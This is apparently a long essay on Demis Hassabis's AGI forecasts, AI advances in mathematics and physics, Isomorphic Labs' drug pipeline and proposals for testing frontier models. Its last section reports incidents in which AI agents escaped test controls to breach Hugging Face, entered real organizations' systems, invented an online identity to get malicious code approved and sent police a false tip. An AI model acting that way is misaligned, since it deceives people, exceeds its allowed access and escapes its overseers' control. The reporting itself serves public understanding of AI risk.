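In recent years most forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do, especially in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, about 28 years earlier than that estimate, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

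The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better but was still surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Spreading the median 60% evenly over the fifteen years gives only about a 4% chance in any one year, though an early success doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

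Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had published a case for AGI by 2030 and joined the same panel in August 2025. He gave a 7% chance of a comparable result in mathematics by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off". The table shows other forecasts that he and the panel made.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
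| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, made the same mistake. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the coming advances in mathematics, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Sceptics were right about the economy, though. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

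Laboratory leaders have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on a small independent website, had settled five well-known predictions by September. One came true: an AI, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The site marks four as missed:

- Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
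- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The success rate of one in five is less damning than it sounds, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Amodei's prediction was also much closer than Hinton's. Anthropic, his company, reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September 2026, so his prediction was less than a year late there.

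Forecasters who wrote down detailed predictions did fairly well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at 70% to 90%. They had expected the largest AI company to earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. They had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and it had not. Benaich's previous report had a weaker record. By his own marking, two of its ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

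Forecasts about well-defined problems have mostly come true early, while predictions that AI would replace a profession or surpass people in general have come true late or not at all. This pattern, which Kapoor and colleagues would expect, counts against Hassabis's date because AGI as he defines it has to match people in general, not just achieve a record score in mathematics.

As a rough correction, Todd suggests that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take six to eighteen. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives a range from October 2028 to October 2035. The rule comes from much shorter forecasts, and errors may not grow in proportion to how far ahead a forecast looks. Amodei's Davos forecast, which was also for two to three years, will be a better guide when its period ends in January 2028.

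## Why he wants AGI to start with science, and physics in particular

Hassabis wants AGI mainly for science. According to 澎湃新闻, he repeated in the October profile the plan he once gave DeepMind's investors: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." The plan assumes that curing diseases and finding the laws of physics are both limited by a shortage of intelligence. That is plausible when a problem is hard because nobody has had the right idea, but less so when the answer depends on an experiment that nobody has built.

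He most wants to use AGI himself for physics. InternetUA quotes him as wanting "to use AGI to understand the nature of reality". He hopes to work with his AGI systems and great human scientists on the next level of physics, and says this is probably one of the first things to do. He doesn't predict that they will succeed or give a date. He expects plenty of work to remain, and says even getting all his evenings back for thinking would not be enough.

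He predicts that the public will feel the benefits of AI first in health. 澎湃新闻 also writes that he sees AGI's 首要 ("foremost") value in speeding up scientific discovery rather than in automating everyday tasks. "Foremost" here refers to importance, not to which field AGI will change first.

He gave a fuller ranking to James Manyika, a senior Google executive, in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation for the journal *Dædalus* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He put health first among the benefits he hoped for, followed by energy, climate and the environment. Fundamental physics was not on the list, although he said that the biggest questions about reality had "haunted" him since childhood. His examples were what time is, what gravity is, and how they fit together with the quantum world.

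Hassabis also told Manyika that AI would be a tool for "the next decade or so", with human experts supplying the hypotheses, and might become more like a collaborator after that. This conflicts with his October forecast, because AGI as he defines it would produce its own hypotheses, and he now expects it by 2029. He probably changed his mind in between. The conversation appeared in the journal's Winter/Spring 2026 issue, and that winter he was still saying AGI was five to ten years away.

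### Nature as something a neural network can learn

Hassabis bases his case for using AI in science on the idea that most things in nature have a stable structure that "evolved and survived over time". His examples are the behaviour of a cell, the shape of a mountain and the orbit of a planet. If some process shaped these things, they should contain patterns that a neural network may be able to learn.

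Learning the patterns matters because many scientific problems have far too many possible answers to check. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 10²⁸² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. AlphaFold learned from known proteins which shapes were plausible and looked only among those. AlphaGo did much the same with the 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions in Go. Hassabis calls the training "precompute". The developer does an enormous calculation once, and the trained network can then answer each new question quickly.

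He looks for three features in a problem before trying today's AI on it:

- It involves a search through a huge number of combinations.
- There is enough data to learn from, or a simulator that can generate more.
- It has a clear objective, such as winning a game or minimizing a system's energy.

He also prefers what he calls "root node" problems, whose solutions open up whole new branches of research.

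The argument about survival works much better for biology than for fundamental physics. Proteins that folded unreliably would have harmed the organisms that made them, and planets on unstable orbits would have crashed or drifted away. But as far as anyone knows, no such process selected the law of gravity from a set of rival laws. Physicists have good reason to expect simple patterns in the basic laws because they have kept finding them since Newton. That is a separate argument, and it gives no assurance that a neural network can find the next pattern.

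Learning a pattern is also different from understanding it. Mullainathan's orbit model, for example, failed to find Newton's law. An accurate prediction may be enough for a drug designer, but Hassabis wants to know what time and gravity are, and even a network that predicted every measurement correctly might not explain them.

He also conjectures that information is more fundamental than matter or energy, and he suspects that quantum systems have a simpler underlying description that a classical (non-quantum) computer could handle. Physicists generally think that classical computers cannot model large quantum systems because the description grows too fast. A system of n two-state particles takes up to 2ⁿ numbers to describe, so 300 particles could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If neural networks turned out to model many quantum systems well, that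 would be a remarkable discovery about those systems. It would not show that quantum theory is incomplete, since the systems found in nature might just be unusually easy to model.

### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

By the autumn of 2026 AI was extremely good at one part of a theoretical physicist's job. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from experts, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

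Five AI agents worked on the problems without hints. They could write and run programs, and had eight hours for most tasks. Each agent attempted the set once with web search and once without. The costs below are averages at list prices for the run with web search.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
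| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Astra's score was lower at first because its answers to several problems differed from the experts'. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. Web search made only a small difference, which suggests that the models had memorized much of the physics literature. GLM even did better without it, largely because an early sign error in its run with search spoiled a set of linked problems.

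The humans chose the problems and made sure each had an answer, which is the part Hassabis considers hardest. They often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some parameters. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that known techniques are enough to solve them, though the results are new and sometimes publishable. They also write that autonomous agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

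In the one problem that no agent solved, the agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve, the reverse of the usual calculation. This is closer to discovering a law, so the failure suggests that agents may be bad at that kind of work. But the solution also relied on a loose reading of the question, and a single slightly unfair problem can't show that they are.

### Two proofs in number theory

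AI has gone much further in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. As a consequence, the number of primes up to x can differ from a standard estimate by at most

√x ln x / 8π

for every x above about 2,657. There are some 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

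On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. It extends a method that earlier mathematicians had used on a simpler version of the problem. That method uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate the vanishing with a long chain of operations called theta lifts.

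Alpöge contributed a lot to the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had prepared for the problem since he was a student, and he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Other AI results have needed much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

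Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Lean's user community declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. But Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole proof. A prose version that he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages.

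Google DeepMind's result came on 2 December, in two papers totalling 261 pages. It concerns how unique factorization breaks down in larger number systems. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 factors into primes only as 2 × 3. If √−5 is also allowed, 6 also equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure the breakdown in each such system with an object called the class group, whose statistics Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984.

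One of their predictions concerns the elements x of the class group for which 5x = 0. The number of such elements, including zero itself, is always a power of 5, such as 1, 5 or 25. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that this number would average exactly 2 over all the systems built from the square root of a negative number. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the equivalent result for 3 in 1971. For 5, nobody had even shown that the average stays below some fixed limit, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

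Google DeepMind's Cogentic is a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. A coordinator splits the problem into several approaches, and separate agents attempt a proof with each. Reviewing agents treat every step as wrong until it is justified. Some examine one draft at a time, and others compare drafts to look for shared mistakes. If a draft fails, the system keeps any intermediate results that hold up and records the dead ends. The coordinator is not allowed to guess the answer or favour an approach.

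Cogentic first showed that the average grows very slowly at most, then that it stays below a fixed limit, and finally that it equals 2. One of its tricks was to replace the equation 5x = 0 with two smaller ones. If y = 2x, then 2y = 4x, which equals −x exactly when 5x = 0. The pair 2x = y and 2y = −x is therefore equivalent to 5x = 0, and each equation in it is about as simple as 3x = 0, the case mathematicians already understood. Counting the solutions was still difficult, and Cogentic used ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics, to show that the errors cancel.

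The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. 新智元 writes that Cogentic completed the proof by itself and that Pagano worked out its main idea afterwards. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the system worked under his guidance. Both may be right, since the researchers pushed the agents to find the exact value after the agents had found a limit. Pagano then turned the trick into a general method for other primes, which the agents used to find further results, including a new proof of the 1971 theorem. The agents also translated the main theorems into Lean, which accepted them. The proof settles the case of 5, but most of Cohen and Lenstra's predictions remain unproved.

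Neither proof gives Hassabis what he asked for. In the conversation with Manyika, his example of true creativity was thinking of the Riemann hypothesis, as Riemann did, rather than proving it. Pagano's general method is a similar but smaller case, because a person saw what the agents' trick might be good for. Hassabis also said he would want several examples of AI inventing new physics or important conjectures before considering a system even a candidate for AGI.

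### Quantum gravity from question to test

Quantum gravity, a problem that has occupied Hassabis since childhood, is an example of where AI can already help a physicist. In general relativity, matter curves space and time, but in quantum theory an object can be in a superposition of two places at once. Physicists do not agree on how space and time curve around such an object.

That question is too broad to answer by calculation, so researchers first have to find a smaller one. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off radiation and slowly evaporate, which raised the question of what happens to the information that fell in. Don Page made this question more precise in 1993. If the information survives, the entropy of the radiation, a measure of its disorder, should rise and then fall. The turning point is called the Page time, and physicists can calculate it in simplified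 models.

AI agents are least useful at this stage. Chandra and colleagues find that when a problem is too hard, agents are bad at switching to an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people would find dull. The researchers acknowledge that these are impressions from experience, so better prompting might change them.

The next step is to propose a theory. Physicists can treat gravity like the other forces at low energies, where quantum corrections to it are tiny. The corrections grow roughly as (E/Eₚ)², where E is the energy of the particles involved and Eₚ is the Planck energy:

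Eₚ = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant, and a GeV is a unit of energy used in particle physics. As E approaches Eₚ, more and more kinds of correction become significant, each with its own unknown constant, so the theory stops making useful predictions. String theory avoids this by replacing point-like particles with tiny strings. In loop quantum gravity, space is made of discrete pieces.

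Hassabis's three conditions show why this is a harder target than protein folding. String theory easily meets the first, since physicists often estimate that it allows around 10⁵⁰⁰ universes. It fails the second, because nobody has data from near the Planck energy, and nobody can build a trustworthy simulator without already knowing the theory. It partly meets the third, because an AI system could search for a version that reproduces the known particles. But many versions might do so, and the right theory might not involve strings at all.

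AI already does well at calculation. One of the 50 problems asked for the Page time of a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, in a four-dimensional model. The Page time comes when the area of one surface, which grows with time, equals the fixed area of another. A 2020 paper had solved the five-dimensional case. One of its authors took about a day to adapt the calculation, and other experts would have needed several days. Astra solved the problem without help. Gemini and GLM found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

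Longer projects don't take agents much time either. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on complete physics research tasks, Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.73 hours and $26.91 per task. These figures don't measure the quality of the research.

Testing the theory takes far longer. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, collides protons at 13,600 GeV. At that energy (E/Eₚ)² is about 10⁻³⁰, so the corrections are hopelessly small. In 2017 two groups of physicists proposed an experiment that needs no accelerator. It would place two tiny masses near each other, each in a superposition of two positions. If gravity follows quantum rules, their attraction should entangle them, which means that measurements on the two would show correlations that no classical force could create. The size of the effect depends on

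Gm²t / ħd

where m is each mass, d the distance between them and t the time they spend together. With masses of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms held 0.2 millimetres apart for 2.5 seconds, this comes to about 0.8, which is large enough to measure in principle. However, the heaviest particles that physicists have put in two clearly separate places are more than a million times lighter. A positive result would also leave the choice of theory open, because string theory and its main rivals should all predict it.

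An AI system could help design such an experiment and analyse its results, but people would still have to build it and remove every source of disturbance. Hassabis told Manyika that AI might make scientists ten or even a hundred times more efficient. If the theoretical work took five years and the experiment fifteen, a tenfold gain that applied only to the theory would cut the total from 20 years to 15.5. A hundredfold gain would save only about five months more.

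### Whether physics has to wait for data

AI has already begun to transform mathematics, and there is good reason to think AGI would transform it before physics, because computers can check proofs but physical theories need physical evidence. Volunteers and their computers needed about a day to become confident in a proof that no human understands. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but detectors didn't pick them up until 2015. The proof checker Lean could check that a conclusion follows from the assumptions of string theory, but not whether strings exist.

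Checkable proofs also make it easier to train models on mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The 50 physics problems are weak evidence against this, because the experts chose problems whose answers a computer could check, and these test the part of physics most like mathematics.

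But physicists already have plenty of data they can't explain. Galaxies rotate as if they contained much more matter than telescopes can see. Neutrinos have mass, although the original Standard Model of particle physics gives them none. One way of measuring the universe's expansion rate gives about 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a distance of about 3.3 million light years), and another gives about 73. An AGI could start on these puzzles immediately. Quantum theory began this way, with Planck trying to explain measurements of the glow of hot objects.

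Even a theory of quantum gravity could be checked against a number, the energy of empty space. The universe's expansion is speeding up, which suggests that this energy is small but not zero. A simple estimate from quantum theory gives a value about 10¹²⁰ times too large. A theory that produced the right figure without any adjustment would attract a lot of attention, but a single number is easy to match by accident or by tinkering.

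Existing data would be most useful where there is a lot of it. Researchers could give an AI system half of the galaxies in a survey, ask for a theory and test it on the other half, which would guard against explanations that merely fit what the system had seen. They cannot split the data this way for the energy of empty space. AI could also make the shortage of experiments worse. If a plausible theory costs a few dollars to produce, physicists will soon have thousands to test and no more laboratories than before.

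Dark matter or the universe's expansion rate would therefore be a more promising first project for Hassabis's AGI than quantum gravity. Even there, physicists would probably want an experiment to confirm a new prediction before they accepted a new theory.

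## Drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis expects people to feel the benefits of AI first in health. 澎湃新闻 quotes him as describing the obstacles there as "hard things, but not impossible things". His own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is a good test of that expectation. Its software reportedly designs molecules in days, and the company has raised about $7.7 billion. Yet in mid-November 2026, five years after he founded it, none of its drugs had entered a human trial.

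### From a protein to a medicine

Drug developers usually start with a target, a protein that helps cause a disease. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, for example, a mutation joins two genes and produces an enzyme that keeps white blood cells dividing. The drug imatinib fits into a pocket on that enzyme and blocks it. Researchers first had to discover that the enzyme drives the disease, which they could not have learned from even a perfect model of its shape.

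Chemists then look for a molecule that binds to the target. They alter it until it binds strongly, leaves other proteins alone, dissolves, gets into cells and is not too toxic. They express the strength of binding as a dissociation constant, K. At a drug concentration C, the share of the target proteins with a drug molecule attached is

C / (C + K)

so a smaller K means stronger binding. If K is 10 nanomolar (a unit of concentration), a concentration of 90 nanomolar occupies 90% of the target. If K is 100, the same concentration occupies only 47%, and reaching 90% takes ten times as much of the drug, with a greater risk of side effects.

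The developer tests the best candidate in cells and animals, partly to find a safe starting dose, then asks a regulator for permission to try it in people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials involve up to a few hundred patients and give the first real evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

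In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis says that bringing a drug from target to market takes ten years on average and that only about 10% of drugs succeed. In the newsletter preipomedia's *The Breakdown*, Isomorphic's head of drug design, Rebecca Paul, gives the same 10% success rate for compounds that enter human trials and says the whole process costs up to $3 billion.

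Hassabis plans to search for and design drugs almost entirely on computers and use the laboratory only to check the results. That would shorten the chemists' part of the work, but animal studies and human trials would take about as long as before, because researchers have to wait to see what a drug does to a living body.

### What AlphaFold and IsoDDE predict

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 breakthrough in predicting protein structures, relies heavily on evidence from evolution. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The network combines many such clues with patterns from known structures to predict where the atoms go.

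AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. Evolutionary data helps less with drugs, because a newly invented drug has no relatives in other species. The model has to generalize from the drugs and binding pockets in its training data, and later tests found that it did worse on unfamiliar ones. These often matter most when designing a new kind of drug.

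In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs' technical report *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) described a more accurate system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). Its best-known result comes from Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that tests whether software can predict where a small molecule sits on a protein. A prediction usually counts as accurate if it is within about two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of the position found by experiment. On the cases least like its training data, IsoDDE was right about half the time and AlphaFold 3 about a quarter of the time, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller on cases more like the training data.

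In its own summary of the report, Isomorphic Labs (2026) gives three more results:

- **Antibodies:** on 334 pairs of antibodies and their targets, IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3.
- **Binding strength:** it could beat the best physics simulations, which are slow and need a structure from an experiment to start from. IsoDDE doesn't need one.
- **Hidden pockets:** it found a binding site on the protein cereblon that opens only when a molecule binds there. For 15 years, researchers had believed that cereblon had one main site for drugs.

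The cereblon result is less impressive than it sounds, because other scientists had just found the second site by experiment and the company chose the example itself. A prediction published before the experiment would have been much better evidence.

Scientific American reports that the results impressed scientists in the field, but that Isomorphic is keeping the model private. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests or try harder ones. Because IsoDDE gets about half of the hardest cases wrong, chemists still have to check its answers in the laboratory.

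### Designing a molecule in days

By October the company was using these predictions to design molecules automatically. 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026) is an excited account of a five-year review by Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg. It describes one case, "Target D". A designer specifies the target, the desired effect on it and properties such as solubility. An AI agent then generates molecules and keeps improving them over two to four days, trying many different chemical structures at first and later concentrating on the most promising ones.

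The requirements often conflict, since a change that makes a molecule more potent can also make it more toxic. The agent therefore searches for molecules on the Pareto frontier, where no property can improve without another getting worse.

新智元 wrote in its headline that the AI conquered a chemical universe of 10⁶⁰ possible molecules in days. The AI can't have checked them one by one, so it must use what it has learned to choose where to look, as AlphaGo does. It can still search far more widely than conventional screening, in which a company tests a fixed library of 100,000 to a billion compounds.

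According to 新智元, the new molecules easily beat reference molecules that had taken people three to five years to develop. However, the reference molecules came from published research, so the software may have been trained on them. No such data would exist for a target that nobody had worked on.

If Target D is typical, AGI has less to add to drug design than one might expect, because today's software would already have cut the search from years to days.

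### The money and the trial dates

Isomorphic raised $600 million in its first outside funding round in the spring of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It announced a second round of $2.1 billion on 12 May 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) and a third of $5 billion on 17 November. The last two were the largest investments in any biotech company that year, according to Jensen (2026). The three rounds total $7.7 billion, which would pay for two or three medicines at Paul's upper figure of $3 billion each.

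Partnerships with drug companies are somewhat better evidence that the molecules work than investors' money is, because drug companies know how to judge a molecule. Novartis signed a deal in 2024 and expanded it a year later. Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson are also partners, and the newest partner, MSD, is contributing its own data to a project on cancer drugs (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*).

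Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported in January that Isomorphic Labs had moved its target for the first human trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. In April, according to Mugglehead, Jaderberg would not give a firm date. The table includes later statements.

| Date | Who | What they said about the first trial | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
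| 2025 | Hassabis | By the end of 2025 | Reuters |
| 20 January 2026 | Hassabis, at Davos | By the end of 2026 | Reuters |
| January 2026 | Hassabis, in an interview at Davos | "Hopefully" moving towards trials by the end of the year, if earlier tests succeed | Fortune |
| April 2026 | Jaderberg | Soon | Mugglehead |
| October 2026 | The company's plan | First application and first trial by the end of 2026 | 澎湃新闻 |
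| 17 November 2026 | Hassabis | The money will help drive the first programs "towards clinical trials" | Isomorphic Labs |

The November press release from Isomorphic Labs (2026) gives no date and does not name the first candidate. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) confirms that no candidate was in trials by then. In the United States, a developer can normally start a trial 30 days after applying, unless the regulator objects. To start a trial there by the end of December, Isomorphic would have had to apply by about 1 December.

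A year's delay is ordinary in this industry and is not a sign that the molecules failed, but it is a reason to be wary of Hassabis's dates. He was wrong by at least ten months when predicting his own company's progress no more than a year ahead. He is now predicting AGI, which nobody has ever built, within two to three years.

### If AGI arrived in 2029

Suppose AGI arrives in mid-2029 and cuts the design of a molecule to a few weeks. The table starts from the point where researchers already have a target, and it uses round figures for the other stages, which vary widely between diseases.

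| Stage | Usual time | Time with AGI | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the molecule | 4 years | A few weeks | – |
| Laboratory and animal tests, permission | 1 year | 1 year | – |
| Phase 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 50% |
| Phase 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 30% |
| Phase 3 | 3 years | 3 years | 60% |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | 1 year | 90% |
| Total | 12 years | Just over 8 years | 8% |

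The new drug would reach patients in the second half of 2037 instead of 2041. If the whole process normally took ten years, as Hassabis says, and design still took four of them, the drug would reach patients in 2035.

Any single candidate would probably fail, since only about 8% of those that enter trials would reach the market. With n candidates, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.081)ⁿ

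Hassabis told Fortune that Isomorphic had about 17 drug programs. If one candidate from each entered trials, and the candidates succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one approved drug would be about 76%. But the same software helped to design them all, so they may share a weakness.

AGI might also improve a drug's odds of succeeding in trials. Better-designed molecules should cause fewer safety problems, which would help most in Phase 1. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues made the first systematic analysis of AI-discovered drugs in trials and found that 80% to 90% passed Phase 1. Few had completed Phase 2, and about 40% of those passed, which is not clearly better than the rate for other drugs. If 85% of drugs passed Phase 1 and the other rates stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 8% to 14%.

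Phase 2 success is harder to improve by designing better molecules, because many drugs fail there even though they hit their target, which turns out not to matter enough to the disease. An AGI that understood disease well enough to choose better targets could do more good than one that designed molecules faster. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate to 60% would double the number of drugs that reach patients. Isomorphic plans to spend some of its new money on understanding how diseases work, which suggests it sees the same problem.

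Trials can also go much faster when a drug works extremely well. Doctors gave imatinib to the first patient in June 1998, and US regulators approved it less than three years later, in May 2001, without waiting for the final Phase 3 results. At that pace, and allowing a year for laboratory and animal tests, a drug that AGI designed in 2029 could reach patients by the middle of 2033. AGI could perhaps save more time by finding suitable patients and preparing the paperwork. But a trial that measures whether a cancer drug keeps people alive for five years would still take at least five years.

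### Cures and public trust

According to 程, Hassabis believes curing major diseases is the most effective way to get ordinary people to accept AI. But if AGI arrives in 2029, people will probably live with it for four to eight years before they can take a medicine it designed. They will form their opinions of it well before then, from its effects on their jobs and daily lives.

Isomorphic's current candidates are already in development. If one entered Phase 1 in early 2027, it could reach the market in early 2034 at the usual pace, or around the end of 2029 at imatinib's pace. An AI-designed cancer drug could therefore appear around the time Hassabis expects AGI, but only if one of the company's first candidates were exceptionally good. Even then, the drug might extend patients' lives by months or years rather than cure them.

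Hassabis could still be right that people will feel the benefits first in health, since software that helps doctors diagnose disease doesn't require a new drug. A cure is less certain to change what people think of AI, because most patients don't know how a company found the drug they take, and someone who recovers from cancer may well credit the doctors.

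## Whether society is ready: his proposals and the replies

In April 2025, when he expected AGI in five to ten years, Hassabis told TIME magazine that it was coming very soon and that he wasn't sure society was quite ready. He has since cut his estimate to two or three years and proposed a system for testing the most capable models before release. By December 2026, companies and governments had begun some of the work he asked for, often after something had gone wrong, but Congress had not yet passed a strong AI law.

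### What he has warned about

In the TIME interview, Hassabis worried most about the lack of international standards and cooperation in the last stages before AGI. A year later, in May 2026, he told Axios that the coming year of AI agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. He called Anthropic's Mythos model, which had caught businesses and governments unprepared, "a good warning shot across the bow". At Stanford he said "we don't have long to prepare".

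A practice run helps with some problems more than others. When an agent breaks out of a test environment, engineers learn how to build a better environment. Governments can't practise for mass unemployment in the same way, because today's agents have not caused any.

In July 2026, Hassabis warned in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months open-source models could have the hacking abilities that worried governments that year, along with much more serious biological and nuclear ones. Anyone can download such a model, and no government can recall it. The 18 months end in January 2028, nine months before his range for AGI begins, so people who think his AGI forecast is far too early could still take this warning seriously.

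He gave another warning at a summit in Dublin on 14 October, a week before the profile appeared, calling the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet", according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He said such incidents could become major "looking into next year and the next couple years" if companies and governments did not do more to secure AI systems. ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar “incidentes graves” en uno o dos años* (2026) also reports the warning as a conditional possibility. Kanchwala relays a stronger version from another outlet, in which the industry "is heading for" a serious incident unless standards rise.

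The incidents behind the warning were real but did little damage. 刘 (2026) describes several in *谷歌首席科学家警告*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had got past the controls that kept them off the internet. The agents then broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached a small amount of private data. Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. A Claude model had also invented an online identity to try to get a person to approve malicious code.

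In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's testers had asked Claude to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages without telling it to leave forms alone. The police website's spam filter caught the tip.

刘 cautions that many of these incidents began in researchers' tests, so they don't show that AI can already run attacks beyond anyone's control. But they do reveal that some of the industry's most safety-conscious companies could not reliably isolate a test from the outside world, which is a fairly basic precaution.

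### A standards body for frontier models

In July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States set up a body to test frontier models. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whichever country it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Weaker models, such as those of most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
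2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it together with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. They look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They also check whether agents try to get around safeguards or deceive people.
4. The developer and the body deal with any critical weaknesses that appear after release.
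5. The body replaces outdated tests, perhaps every three months at first. It eventually writes its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. If the danger became serious, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

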